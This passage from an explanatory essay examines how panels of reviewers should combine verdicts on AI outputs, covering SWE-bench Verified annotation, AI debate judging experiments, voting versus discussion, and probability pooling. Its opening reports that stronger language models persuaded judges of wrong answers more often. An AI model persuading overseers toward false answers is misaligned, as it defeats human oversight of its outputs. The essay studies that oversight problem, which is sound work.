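Greater persuasive skill may also work against reviewers without any special training. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and others (2024) in which a language model tried to convince a judge of one answer. Stronger models persuaded judges more often, and the judges became less accurate. Such experiments make the model defend the wrong answer about half the time, far more often than a good model would give a wrong answer on its own.

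### SWE-bench Verified: three annotators per problem

SWE-bench tests how well AI models fix software. Each problem gives the model a description of a real fault or request from an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. Some of the problems are unfair because the description is too vague or the tests reject correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI set up a human panel to remove these. Someone later rechecked the problems the panel had passed, which is rarely done, though the panel was judging test problems rather than AI outputs.

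According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three working separately on each. They rated each problem's description and tests from 0 (no fault) to 3 (severe). OpenAI kept the highest of the three ratings and removed any problem rated 2 or more, so a single reviewer could remove a problem (an any-flag rule). This removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that these probably included many sound ones. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining problems for SWE-bench Verified.

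The rule was very strict, but many flawed problems still got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems from the set of 500, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

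The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were those its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the whole set would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low.

The instructions directed annotators to the faults in most of the 82 problems, so a lack of guidance doesn't explain why they missed them. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told annotators to look carefully for tests that rely on a function name, variable name or error message missing from the description. One of the problems that the audit rejected has this fault. Its tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The instructions also said that tests should not check unrelated functionality.

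The annotators may still have been too lenient. A rating of 1 meant that the tests might reject "some unusual solutions", and a problem with three such ratings passed. Some annotators may have noticed a fault and considered it minor. The instructions also had a full section on tests that reject correct fixes, but only a general question about "other major issues" to cover tests that accept wrong ones. OpenAI later reviewed another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and gave tests that accept incomplete fixes their own category, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Human reviewers chose it as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's problems.

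Hindsight probably explains part of the difference, because it is much easier to see that a test is unfair after a good solution has failed it. The 2024 annotators saw the description, the original fix and the tests, and had to imagine how somebody else might solve the problem. By 2026 OpenAI had many failed attempts to examine. In one case the original developers had fixed three issues at once, but the problem described only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed tests for the other two.

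Some of the annotators' mistakes may also have had a common cause. Their instructions were to study the original fix together with the tests, and a test that uses the name "get_annotation" looks natural to someone who has already seen a fix that creates it. The review procedure would then have produced a shared blind spot, although nobody appears to have tested this on these annotators.

Independent mistakes could explain the number of flawed problems the panel missed, without any shared blind spot. The panel removed about 1,160 problems. If half of those were really flawed, it caught 580 flawed problems and missed the 82 that the audit found, or 12%. Three independent annotators who each catch half of all flaws would together miss 0.5³, or 12.5%. Most of the set went unaudited, so the panel probably missed more, but somewhat less able annotators would account for that too. Six independent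 reviewers who each catch half of all flaws would miss less than 2%, so the audit's larger panel would have found most of the remaining flaws even without hindsight.

The annotators didn't judge every problem alike. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.41 for the tests and a little over 0.2 for the descriptions. Agreement was similarly low when seven software researchers applied the same instructions to 840 other problems, and their agreement on tests was lowest for a project whose code they didn't know well. Such disagreement suits an any-flag panel, where one reviewer's objection is enough to flag a problem. But these figures are averages over all problems, and on the 82 flawed ones that passed, all three annotators had agreed that nothing was seriously wrong.

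OpenAI published the individual ratings, so anyone could check how many of those 82 problems received a 1 for the fault that the audit later found. If most did, the panel saw the faults, but the threshold was too high to exclude the problems. If nearly all the ratings were 0, a shared blind spot would be more plausible, and lowering the threshold would not have helped.

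## Should reviewers discuss a case or vote separately?

The annotators who screened SWE-bench worked separately, so one who noticed an unfair test could not point it out to the other two. Discussion would have allowed that, but it would also have let two confident annotators talk a doubtful third out of a correct objection.

Hastie (2016) contrasts two ways a group can do better than its individual members. Voting and averaging cancel random errors, as in Condorcet's theorem, while discussion pools the members' knowledge and reasons. Discussion probably helps most when members know different things, and least when they have all misread a page in the same way.

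### People judging AI debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried both methods with people judging arguments written by AI. They analysed answers from 507 online participants, who each saw two statements, one true and one false, about a scientific topic that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion or mirror life. Participants chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most then chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements over three short rounds.

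About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Some thought, for example, that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People who believe this tend to reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The researchers asked about these beliefs first and, where necessary, dropped some participants at random to keep the two groups roughly equal in size.

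| Procedure | What the percentages count | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |

In the discussion condition, small groups exchanged text messages for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who only encouraged everyone to take part. Each person then answered a third time in private. Six people switched to the right answer during the discussion and seven switched to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose, from 65.8 to 71.1.

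Most of the improvement in the table's voting rows comes from reading the debate, so the table favours voting less than it seems to. Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards, from 216 people who had answered on their own in three of their experiments. After the debate, 58.6% of individuals in those experiments were right, so a majority of three beat a typical individual by only about four points. Before the debate, 48.5% of individuals were right and majorities did worse than that, as Condorcet's formula predicts for people who are wrong more often than right. Part of the 19-point rise therefore comes from individual accuracy moving from below 50% to above it.

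Voting and discussion finished almost level, at 62.5% and 62.2%, but the first figure counts groups and the second counts people. Carro and colleagues report no test between the two. The advantage of weighting votes by confidence is also small, since it amounts to 47 correct groups instead of 45. (Weighting by track record was impossible, because each person judged only one debate.)

Neither procedure removed a shared misconception. When most members of a voting group started with the false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate, compared with 83.3% for the other groups.

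In the experiment, everyone in a group had read the same debate and was told not to look anything up, so members had few facts to share beyond what they already knew. Doctors who have each checked a different source, such as the patient's record or the patient herself, might gain more from discussion.

### What happened when language models were the judges

Carro and colleagues also formed panels of language models to judge the same debates. They prompted some judges to hold the true general belief and others to hold the false one. In every panel, the judges with one belief outnumbered the others by one, either two to one or four to three. Each belief had the majority in about half of the panels.

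Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority had the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. However, about 4% of the panels never agreed and were counted as wrong, so deadlock could explain much of the drop. Accuracy was 50.0% for panels that discussed without having to agree and 53.8% for panels that voted.

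In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority switched to the majority's view more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite was true in panels that combined different models and gave them different personas.

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
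| Uniform, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Mixed, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Mixed, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The gap in uniform panels of three could be due to chance. The difference between uniform and mixed panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the mixed panels varied both the model and the persona, the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

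Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy under any procedure. This is only weak evidence against larger panels, because the seven-judge panels were designed to always split four to three. In Condorcet's theorem, extra reviewers help because they make a clear majority for the correct answer more likely, which a fixed split rules out. The results may also not carry over to people, because the false beliefs came from prompts, and a model playing a part may defend its view differently from a person who is sincerely mistaken.

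### Why earlier experiments seem to disagree

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues also found in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) that contact with others raised people's confidence without making the group more accurate. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked for numerical estimates, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's estimates on others, and nothing about the group on the rest.

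When people saw others' estimates, their answers became more alike, but the group's average hardly moved closer to the truth. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers. The close agreement would have misled an outsider who took it as a sign of reliability.

The students themselves did improve, however. This follows from an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use, in which every error is squared:

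error of the group's average = average error of the individuals − diversity.

Diversity is the average squared distance between the individual answers and the group's average. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 4, 10 and 13. Their squared errors are 36, 0 and 9, which average 15. The group's average is 9, with a squared error of 1, and the diversity is 14. If all three now adopt 9 as their answer, the average individual error drops from 15 to 1, diversity drops from 14 to 0, and the group's error is still 1. An outsider can then no longer tell from their disagreement that they were unsure.

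*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment most often contrasted with this one, in which people discussed their answers. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people estimated numbers such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to half of the questions. Everyone then answered privately again. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answering a second time without discussion improved the crowd's accuracy by less than 3%.

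That improvement required at least three groups, or 15 people. One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent first answers, and two groups did no better than ten independent people. Discussion made the members of each group more alike but drove different groups further apart, so the groups' errors still varied and averaging could cancel some of them. A clinic with one panel of three to seven doctors has only one group, fewer than the three this improvement required.

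The two experiments therefore conflict less than one would expect from their titles. In both, people's own answers improved after contact with others, but a single group's joint answer did not clearly beat the average of its members' first answers. The large gain that Navajas and colleagues found came from averaging the answers of several groups that had talked separately. Their participants could also exchange reasons, whereas those in Zurich saw only numbers. Even for numerical estimates, the result can depend on how widely and in what direction the first guesses are spread, which *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* examines.

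### Why yes-or-no verdicts are different

Reviewers who discuss a numerical estimate can settle on an average, but the choice to flag a draft or not has no middle option. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, found that when people choose between two options, social influence usually enlarges the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Most of those who switch come from the minority, because people in the majority rarely see a reason to change their answer.

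Discussion can make a group's average estimate more accurate but its vote less accurate. In an example from Becker and colleagues, a committee must choose between buying software for $100,000 and building it, which would cost less. Before discussion, the members' average estimate of the building cost is $132,500, and 60% vote to buy. Afterwards the average estimate is $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but 80% vote to buy. The average falls because a few very high estimates come down, though they stay above $100,000. More members vote to buy because some whose estimates were just below $100,000 move above it. Becker and colleagues conclude that groups that must vote are most accurate when their members judge independently.

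This is a serious problem for subtle failures. Most panels would have started with a majority for sending the ketoacidosis draft, and the reviewers' influence on one another would tend to enlarge that majority.

The order in which people answer matters too. Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, model the chance that a person picks the right option as

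(1 − w) × I + w × S(x).

Here I is the chance that a reviewer would be right on her own, x is the share of others she sees choosing the right option, and w is the weight she gives to them. S is an S-shaped curve, so a person who follows only the others joins a 60% majority more than 60% of the time. Take a doctor who would flag the ketoacidosis draft 25% of the time on her own and gives her colleagues half the weight. Her chance of flagging it falls to 12.5% if she first sees two colleagues approve it, and rises to 62.5% if she first sees both flag it.

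In this model, taking turns is harmful on questions that most people get right, because one early mistake can spread through the group. Answering at the same time and then revising makes the majority more accurate on such questions, as long as people don't give each other's answers too much weight. Yang and Grenier use this to explain why experiments with yes-or-no questions have reached opposite conclusions. On questions that most people get wrong, the pattern reverses, and a correct first speaker can occasionally lead the group to an answer it would otherwise have missed. A panel that decides to discuss a draft might therefore do well to let the person who objects speak first. But the model includes only votes, so it can't show how much a good reason would help that person.

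### What a discussion does to a lone objection

Whether discussion catches more faults also depends on the panel's decision rule. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers each catch 44% of faulty outputs and flag 10% of sound ones. As a result, 41% of faulty outputs and 24% of sound ones get exactly one objection.

Under the any-flag rule, the panel catches 82% of faults, and half of those catches depend on a single reviewer's objection. If a quarter of lone objectors withdrew after a discussion, the catch rate would fall to 72% and the false-alarm rate would fall from 27% to 21%. Discussing only the flagged drafts can't catch more faults under this rule, because a single flag already stops a draft.

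Under majority rule, discussion can help a panel catch a fault that only one reviewer noticed. If half of lone objectors persuaded a colleague, and nobody else changed their mind, the catch rate would rise from 41% to 62%. The false-alarm rate would also rise, from 2.8% to about 15%, if mistaken objectors were just as persuasive.

The benefit of discussion therefore depends on whether people with correct objections are more persuasive than people with mistaken ones. The human discussions of Carro and colleagues produced six good switches and seven bad ones, so they give no sign that correct objectors are more persuasive. Their persuasiveness may depend on who is in the group. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview about the paper *Wise Teamwork*, the researchers recommend teams of self-aware people, who know how far they can trust their own judgments. Some faults are also easier to prove than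 others. An objector can settle a misspelt drug name by pointing at it, but a senior colleague can more easily overrule her doubt about whether a symptom is urgent.

### When each reviewer relies on the others

People may check less carefully if they know that others will check too. Psychologists call the underlying tendency diffusion of responsibility: each person feels less responsible for a task when several people share it. A reviewer can also reach the same point by cold calculation. Under the any-flag rule, her reading changes the outcome for a faulty draft only if she catches the fault and everyone else misses it. With k independent reviewers who each have a catch rate c, the probability of that is

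c × (1 − c)ᵏ⁻¹.

If c is 44%, a doctor reviewing alone catches 44% of faulty drafts. On a panel of three, she is the only one to catch the fault in 14% of them, and on a panel of seven, in 1.4%. Each doctor on a panel could therefore reasonably decide to skim when she is busy.

An any-flag panel of three independent reviewers catches at least as many faults as one careful reviewer until each panel member's catch rate falls from 44% to below about 18%. A majority vote of three has no such margin, because even without any drop it catches slightly fewer faults than one careful reviewer.

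Much of the research on pooled judgments can't show how much reviewers slacken when they know about one another. Kurvers and colleagues, like the researchers at the Chinese hospital, assembled their panels from verdicts that people had given alone. A panel whose members know about one another could do worse than these simulated panels, even if its members were just as skilled.

To measure how many more errors reviewers miss when they share responsibility, a clinic could plant errors in a set of drafts, tell half of its reviewers that two colleagues will check the same drafts, and tell the other half that nobody else will. It could then compare the two groups' catch rates.

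Rewarding each reviewer for her own accuracy can backfire if reviewers see one another's verdicts, because copying the majority is an easy way to seem accurate. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* describes this effect. A reviewer can't copy the others if she must commit to a verdict before seeing theirs. Her recorded verdict also shows whether she missed a planted error, even if a colleague caught it.

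### Sealed verdicts first

A panel can discuss a case and still keep the benefits of independent judgment if its reviewers vote separately before and after the discussion. Each reviewer first records a verdict, a confidence level and the exact passage she objects to, without seeing what the others think. The panel then reveals all the verdicts at once and discusses the objections. Finally, each reviewer votes again in private, and the clinic keeps both sets of votes.

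The evidence is strongest for having reviewers make their own estimates before they talk. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* reports that discussion greatly harmed accuracy when pairs talked first, because they considered too narrow a range of answers. When pairs made independent estimates first, discussion beat averaging on tasks where wild errors were possible, because partners could spot and remove them, but it only matched averaging on scales with natural limits. A reviewer's probability that a draft is faulty has to fall between 0% and 100%, so the result for scales with limits is probably the better guide for a panel.

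Results from Estimize, a website where professionals, amateurs and students predict companies' earnings, also favour sealed judgments. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the users' average forecast beat the Wall Street consensus 64% of the time when they couldn't see one another's forecasts, and nearly 57% of the time when they could.

The order of the steps resembles the Delphi method, in which people answer a private questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers or arguments, and answer again. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites evidence that estimates were more accurate with such feedback than without it. Some evidence also supports a private final vote. In Buenos Aires, averaging people's revised private answers gave better results overall than averaging the answers their groups had agreed on, although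 this varied by question. The fall in accuracy among language models that had to reach a consensus is also some evidence for voting privately.

The discussion step has the weakest support. Participants in the discussion condition of Carro and colleagues followed almost exactly this sequence. They answered privately, discussed, and answered privately again, and the discussion made them more confident but no more accurate. A panel that weights votes by confidence should therefore probably use the ratings from before the discussion. After reading the debate but before any discussion, participants whose confidence was at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for participants overall.

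A clinic could save time by discussing only the drafts on which its reviewers disagree. With the catch and false-alarm rates used above and a base rate of 1%, three reviewers would disagree on about 27% of drafts. If the clinic uses the any-flag rule, it could let an objection stand unless the reviewer who raised it withdraws it in the private final vote. Her colleagues could then change her mind but not overrule her. Drafts that all three approve would go out undiscussed, including about 18% of the faulty ones, or more if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

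## How can reviewers' probabilities be combined?

If three doctors each see a 30% chance that a draft is faulty, they may all approve it, and their votes will look the same as if they had all considered it flawless. The clinic would want to know about those doubts, because if missing a faulty draft is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it should hold back any draft with more than a 1-in-21 chance (about 5%) of being faulty.

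Reviewers who report probabilities only have to judge how likely a fault is. The clinic decides how much risk to accept and can change its threshold later without having the drafts reread. Epping and colleagues also got their lowest miss rate for cancerous cells when they used corrected probabilities.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A reviewer is calibrated if faults turn up as often as her probabilities imply. Of the drafts she gives a 20% chance of being faulty, one in five should be faulty. Calibration alone doesn't make her useful. If 10% of all drafts are faulty, a reviewer who gives every draft a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't distinguish faulty drafts from sound ones.

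The Brier score takes both abilities into account. It counts a faulty draft as 1 and a sound one as 0, and averages the squared differences between these numbers and the reviewer's probabilities. A reviewer who gives 80% to a faulty draft and 30% to a sound one scores (0.2² + 0.3²)/2, or 0.065. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

An honest report gives the best expected score. If a reviewer believes that the probability of a fault is q but reports p, her expected score is

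q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p equals q. A contest for first place can weaken this incentive. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, suspect that some top forecasters exaggerated to win, for example by reporting 0.5% when they believed 5%. This improves the score slightly whenever the event doesn't happen, which is most of the time.

A good Brier score, like high accuracy, can mean little when faults are rare. A reviewer who gives every draft the base rate as its probability of being faulty will score 0.09 if 10% of drafts are faulty, and about 0.01 if 1% are. A reviewer has to score lower than that to show any skill.

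### Averages, medians and log odds

Suppose three reviewers rate a draft at 60%, 70% and 80%, and 10% of all drafts are faulty. The simple average and the median of their ratings are both 70%.

The average and the median can differ a lot on clearer cases. If a fault is obvious and the reviewers say 99%, 97% and 70%, the average is 89% and the median is 97%. Probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%, so careless errors near either end mostly push the average towards the middle. The median avoids this, but it can also discard the judgment of the only reviewer who noticed something. If two reviewers say 10% and one says 99%, the median is 10%.

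Averaging log odds gives more weight to probabilities near 0% or 100% than a simple average does. With natural logarithms, ratings of 60%, 70% and 80% have log odds of 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. Their average is 0.88, which converts back to 71%. For the panel with two ratings of 10% and one of 99%, the method gives 52%, while the simple average is 40%.

A reviewer who says 100% has infinite log odds and would overrule everyone else, so ratings need a limit. On a closely related scale, Satopää and colleagues replaced ratings of 100% with 99.99% in their 2021 study and with 99% in a follow-up. The choice of limit matters on a small panel. If the lone objector had said 100%, the log-odds average would be 83% with a limit of 99.99% and 52% with a limit of 99%.

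### How far to push the average

All these methods give an answer between the lowest and highest ratings. If the reviewers noticed different things, the right answer can lie well outside that range.

Before anyone reads the draft, the odds that it is faulty are 1 to 9. A reviewer at 60% puts the odds at 1.5 to 1, which is 13.5 times as high, so her evidence multiplied the odds by 13.5. By the same reasoning, the evidence of the reviewers at 70% and 80% multiplied the odds by 21 and 36. If they held entirely separate evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies all three factors:

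(1/9) × 13.5 × 21 × 36 = 1,134.

Odds of 1,134 to 1 mean a probability of about 99.9%. If all three reviewers had the same evidence, that evidence should count only once. Their ratings then differ only because they interpreted it differently, and about 70% is a reasonable combined probability.

Extremizing covers the range between these cases. It pushes the average away from a starting point, here the base rate. If B is the log odds of the base rate and L is the reviewers' average log odds, then

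pooled log odds = B + a × (L − B).

A factor a of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and a factor equal to the number of reviewers treats their evidence as entirely separate.

| Extremizing factor | Ratings of 60%, 70% and 80% | Three ratings of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same evidence) | 71% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 46% |
| 2 | 98% | 62% |
| 3 (separate evidence) | 99.9% | 86% |

A panel can have good reason to stop a draft that every member thinks is probably sound, as the right-hand column shows. Each reviewer found something that raised the probability of a fault from 10% to 30%, and three separate warning signs together make a fault likely.

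*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) points out that extremizing requires choosing both how far to push forecasts and what to push them away from, which should be the average outcome. Many formulas push away from 50% instead. With a factor of 1.5, these formulas would lower three ratings of 30% to 22%, when the evidence supports raising them to 46%.

A clinic that doesn't know its base rate can't make full use of separate evidence. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which studies how to pool language models' forecasts, includes a rule that substitutes the average of two forecasts for the base rate. For forecasts of 60% and 80%, this rule gives 72%, while Bayes' rule gives 98% if the forecasts rest on separate evidence and the base rate is known to be 10%.

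These calculations also assume that the reviewers took the base rate into account. If they ignored it and judged each draft as though half of all drafts were faulty, the same three ratings would imply a probability of 61% with separate evidence and 21% with shared evidence. The clinic should therefore either tell reviewers the base rate or account for it once itself, after asking them to ignore it. Kong, Wang and Wang (2024) found in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* that pooling two experts' forecasts can work better in the worst case when the experts only partly account for the base rate. One plausible reason is that the pooled forecast then counts the base rate fewer times.

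### Why the ratings don't reveal the right factor

The same probabilities can call for different combined answers, depending on whether the reviewers saw the same evidence. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), two experts predict tomorrow's flip of a coin whose bias could be anything. Each has seen one flip land heads and puts the chance of heads at 2/3. The correct combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips.

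Even then, the full Bayes calculation above would give 4/5, which is too high. The two flips are evidence about the coin's bias, but a coin whose bias is known can still land either way. Similarly, two doctors may find separate signs that a patient is at high risk of a clot, but the signs don't add up to certainty that she has one.

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) examines how much worse a rule for combining two experts' probabilities can do than someone who knows exactly how the experts got their information. If nothing is known about how the experts' evidence overlaps, no rule has a better worst case than always answering 50%. If their evidence is independent once the truth is fixed, a simple log-odds rule does worse than the informed person by less than 0.023 in squared error, even in the worst case. A clinic usually knows something about what its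 reviewers read, so it is better off than in the worst case, but it can't learn this from the ratings alone.

When reviewers hold different evidence, it is reasonable to push their average probability slightly closer to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for one model of forecasting, that a slight push is more likely to improve an average than to harm it when forecasters hold different amounts of information. But three doctors who have all read only the patient's message and the draft share most of their evidence, so a large push would be hard to justify.

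### What forecasting tournaments found

The Good Judgment Project tested many of these methods. It recruited thousands of people for a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Participants gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011, and could update them until each question closed. Each year the project named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and invited them to work together.

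Good Judgment reported that the median superforecaster forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team's. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) concludes that even if the project gained a 10% to 20% advantage by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule, it would have won without it.

Satopää and colleagues (2021) split forecasting errors into bias, noise and missing information. Their example is someone predicting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. With no information, she should say 25%. If she learns the result of the first toss, she should say 50% after heads or 0% after tails, and this variation reflects real information. If she wrongly thinks the coin favours heads, her predictions are too high on average, which is bias. If she reacts to the toss of an unrelated coin, her predictions vary with something irrelevant, which is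 noise.

On 140 questions, forecasts made 30 days before the outcome had an average Brier score of 0.19 for untrained individuals and 0.08 for superforecasters, and lower noise explained about half of the difference. Across the groups studied, removing all noise would have cut the Brier score by roughly 50%, while removing bias or supplying the missing information would each have cut it by roughly 25%. The model counts any variation unrelated to the outcome as noise, so some of the effect attributed to noise could come from errors the model failed to describe.

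This is encouraging for averaging, which removes noise when reviewers' random errors differ. But averaging doesn't remove a bias they share or supply information that none of them has, and a shared blind spot is mostly a problem of bias or missing information. Some noise can also be common to the whole panel, for example if every doctor trusts a draft more because it is well written.

The follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), compared ways of combining the tournament's forecasts. For untrained individuals, the simple average improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but lost about 0.02 because it increased bias and discarded information. Averaging on a scale similar to log odds avoided most of that loss. Averaging 75 forecasters instead of five helped only a little more, so a panel of five would get most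 of the benefit.

They also tested how shared evidence affects a Bayesian extremizing method that assumes some disagreement comes from different evidence. They formed groups of ten from people who worked alone and people from the same team. The method did worse than the log-odds-like average when almost everyone came from one team, because teammates had already shared what they knew and the method treated noise as information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) likewise reports that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing.

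### Choosing or weighting reviewers by track record

A clinic with enough records could give its most accurate reviewers more weight, or ask only them. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, compared 139 elite forecasters with 430 others on 136 questions in the tournament's last year. They combined each group's forecasts with an algorithm that favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by past accuracy and extremized the result. The elite group's score was 0.156 and the larger group's was 0.203. (Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.5.)

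Selecting good forecasters mattered more than the algorithm. A simple average of the elite forecasters' predictions scored 15% better than the full algorithm applied to the larger group. But the elite forecasters worked together in teams, so selection may not explain all of their advantage.

The algorithm gave the most accurate forecaster 13 times the weight of a typical one in the elite group, and 16 times in the larger group. On a panel of three, such weights would let one reviewer nearly decide the result. The panel's average would be 78% if the reviewer at 80% had 13 times the weight of each colleague, and 62% if the reviewer at 60% did. Whether the reviewers' evidence overlaps matters more than this difference, because it can move the answer from 70% to 99.9%. Calibrated reviewers with separate evidence also need no extra weights, unlike reviewers who only vote, because their probabilities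 already reflect the strength of their evidence.

An earlier experiment from the same project also favoured using track records. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to give probabilities or to trade in prediction markets, where a contract's price serves as a probability. It found that market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But according to Penn Almanac, teams of up to 15 made the most accurate forecasts once an algorithm gave more weight to skilled members.

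Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) studied a simpler approach: averaging the judgments of a small "select crowd" with the best records. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, they found that crowds of five did well in a wide range of settings. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes one of their tests, which used economists' forecasts for a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The researchers ranked the economists by accuracy over the previous five quarters. The average of the top ten was more accurate than the average of everyone, and adding lower-ranked economists made it less accurate.

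Soll says the method is meant for 30 to 100 candidates. A hospital group might have that many doctors, but a clinic with five has few to choose from. The economists also learned the true figures every quarter, so five quarters were enough to produce a useful ranking.

### When an informed minority is right

Averaging can hide the judgment of a few people who know something the others don't. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

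One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. The method picks "no" because it gets more votes than people predicted. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't correct the majority's mistake, since both sides are about equally confident.

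Suppose seven doctors review a draft that recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. Two know about the danger and flag the draft, while five approve it. The five expect 5% of the panel to flag the draft. The two know that the danger is obscure and expect 20%. The average prediction is about 9%, but 29% of the panel flagged the draft, so the method classifies it as faulty despite the 5–2 vote to approve it.

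The method works like a quorum set between reviewers' false-alarm and catch rates. At the EduPanel rates, 44% of reviewers flag a faulty output and 10% flag a sound one. A reviewer who is unsure whether an output is faulty should predict that between 10% and 44% of reviewers will flag it. On a very large panel, a faulty output will get more flags than predicted and a sound one fewer. The clinic can therefore use reviewers' predictions to set the quorum, instead of an answer key.

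The method works less well on small panels. If three reviewers know these rates and a base rate of 10%, one who flags should predict that 21% will flag, and one who approves should predict 12%. A single flag is 33% of the vote, well above the average prediction of 15%, so the method gives the same result as the any-flag rule, including its high false-alarm rate. One flag is also just enough to win on a panel of seven, where 52% of sound outputs would raise an alarm if errors were independent.

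Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items and found 21.3% fewer errors than with majority voting.

| Task | People in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 32 to 51 | 48% fewer errors than majority vote |
| General knowledge | 39 | 14% fewer errors than majority vote |
| Skin lesions | 12 or 13 dermatologists | Better agreement with biopsies than majority vote |
| Prices of artworks | 20 | Better agreement with market prices than majority vote |

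Pricing art resembles catching subtle failures. An average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. The method had less room to help on general knowledge questions, because people usually predicted that votes would split almost evenly.

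None of these groups was as small as a typical review panel, and the method's guarantee assumes a very large group of ideal reasoners. The method can't reveal a fault that every reviewer misses, since an answer that nobody gives can't be surprisingly popular. A pedantic objection could also look like an expert one. A doctor who objects to every missing comma may correctly predict that her colleagues won't, just as a doctor who recognises an obscure danger may correctly predict that her colleagues will miss it.

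### When nobody learns the answer

Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. Half of the tournament's questions closed within 82 days, and Atanasov and colleagues had 346 resolved questions from earlier years to set their weights and extremizing factors. A clinic, by contrast, may never learn that a draft it released was faulty, especially if the fault was subtle.

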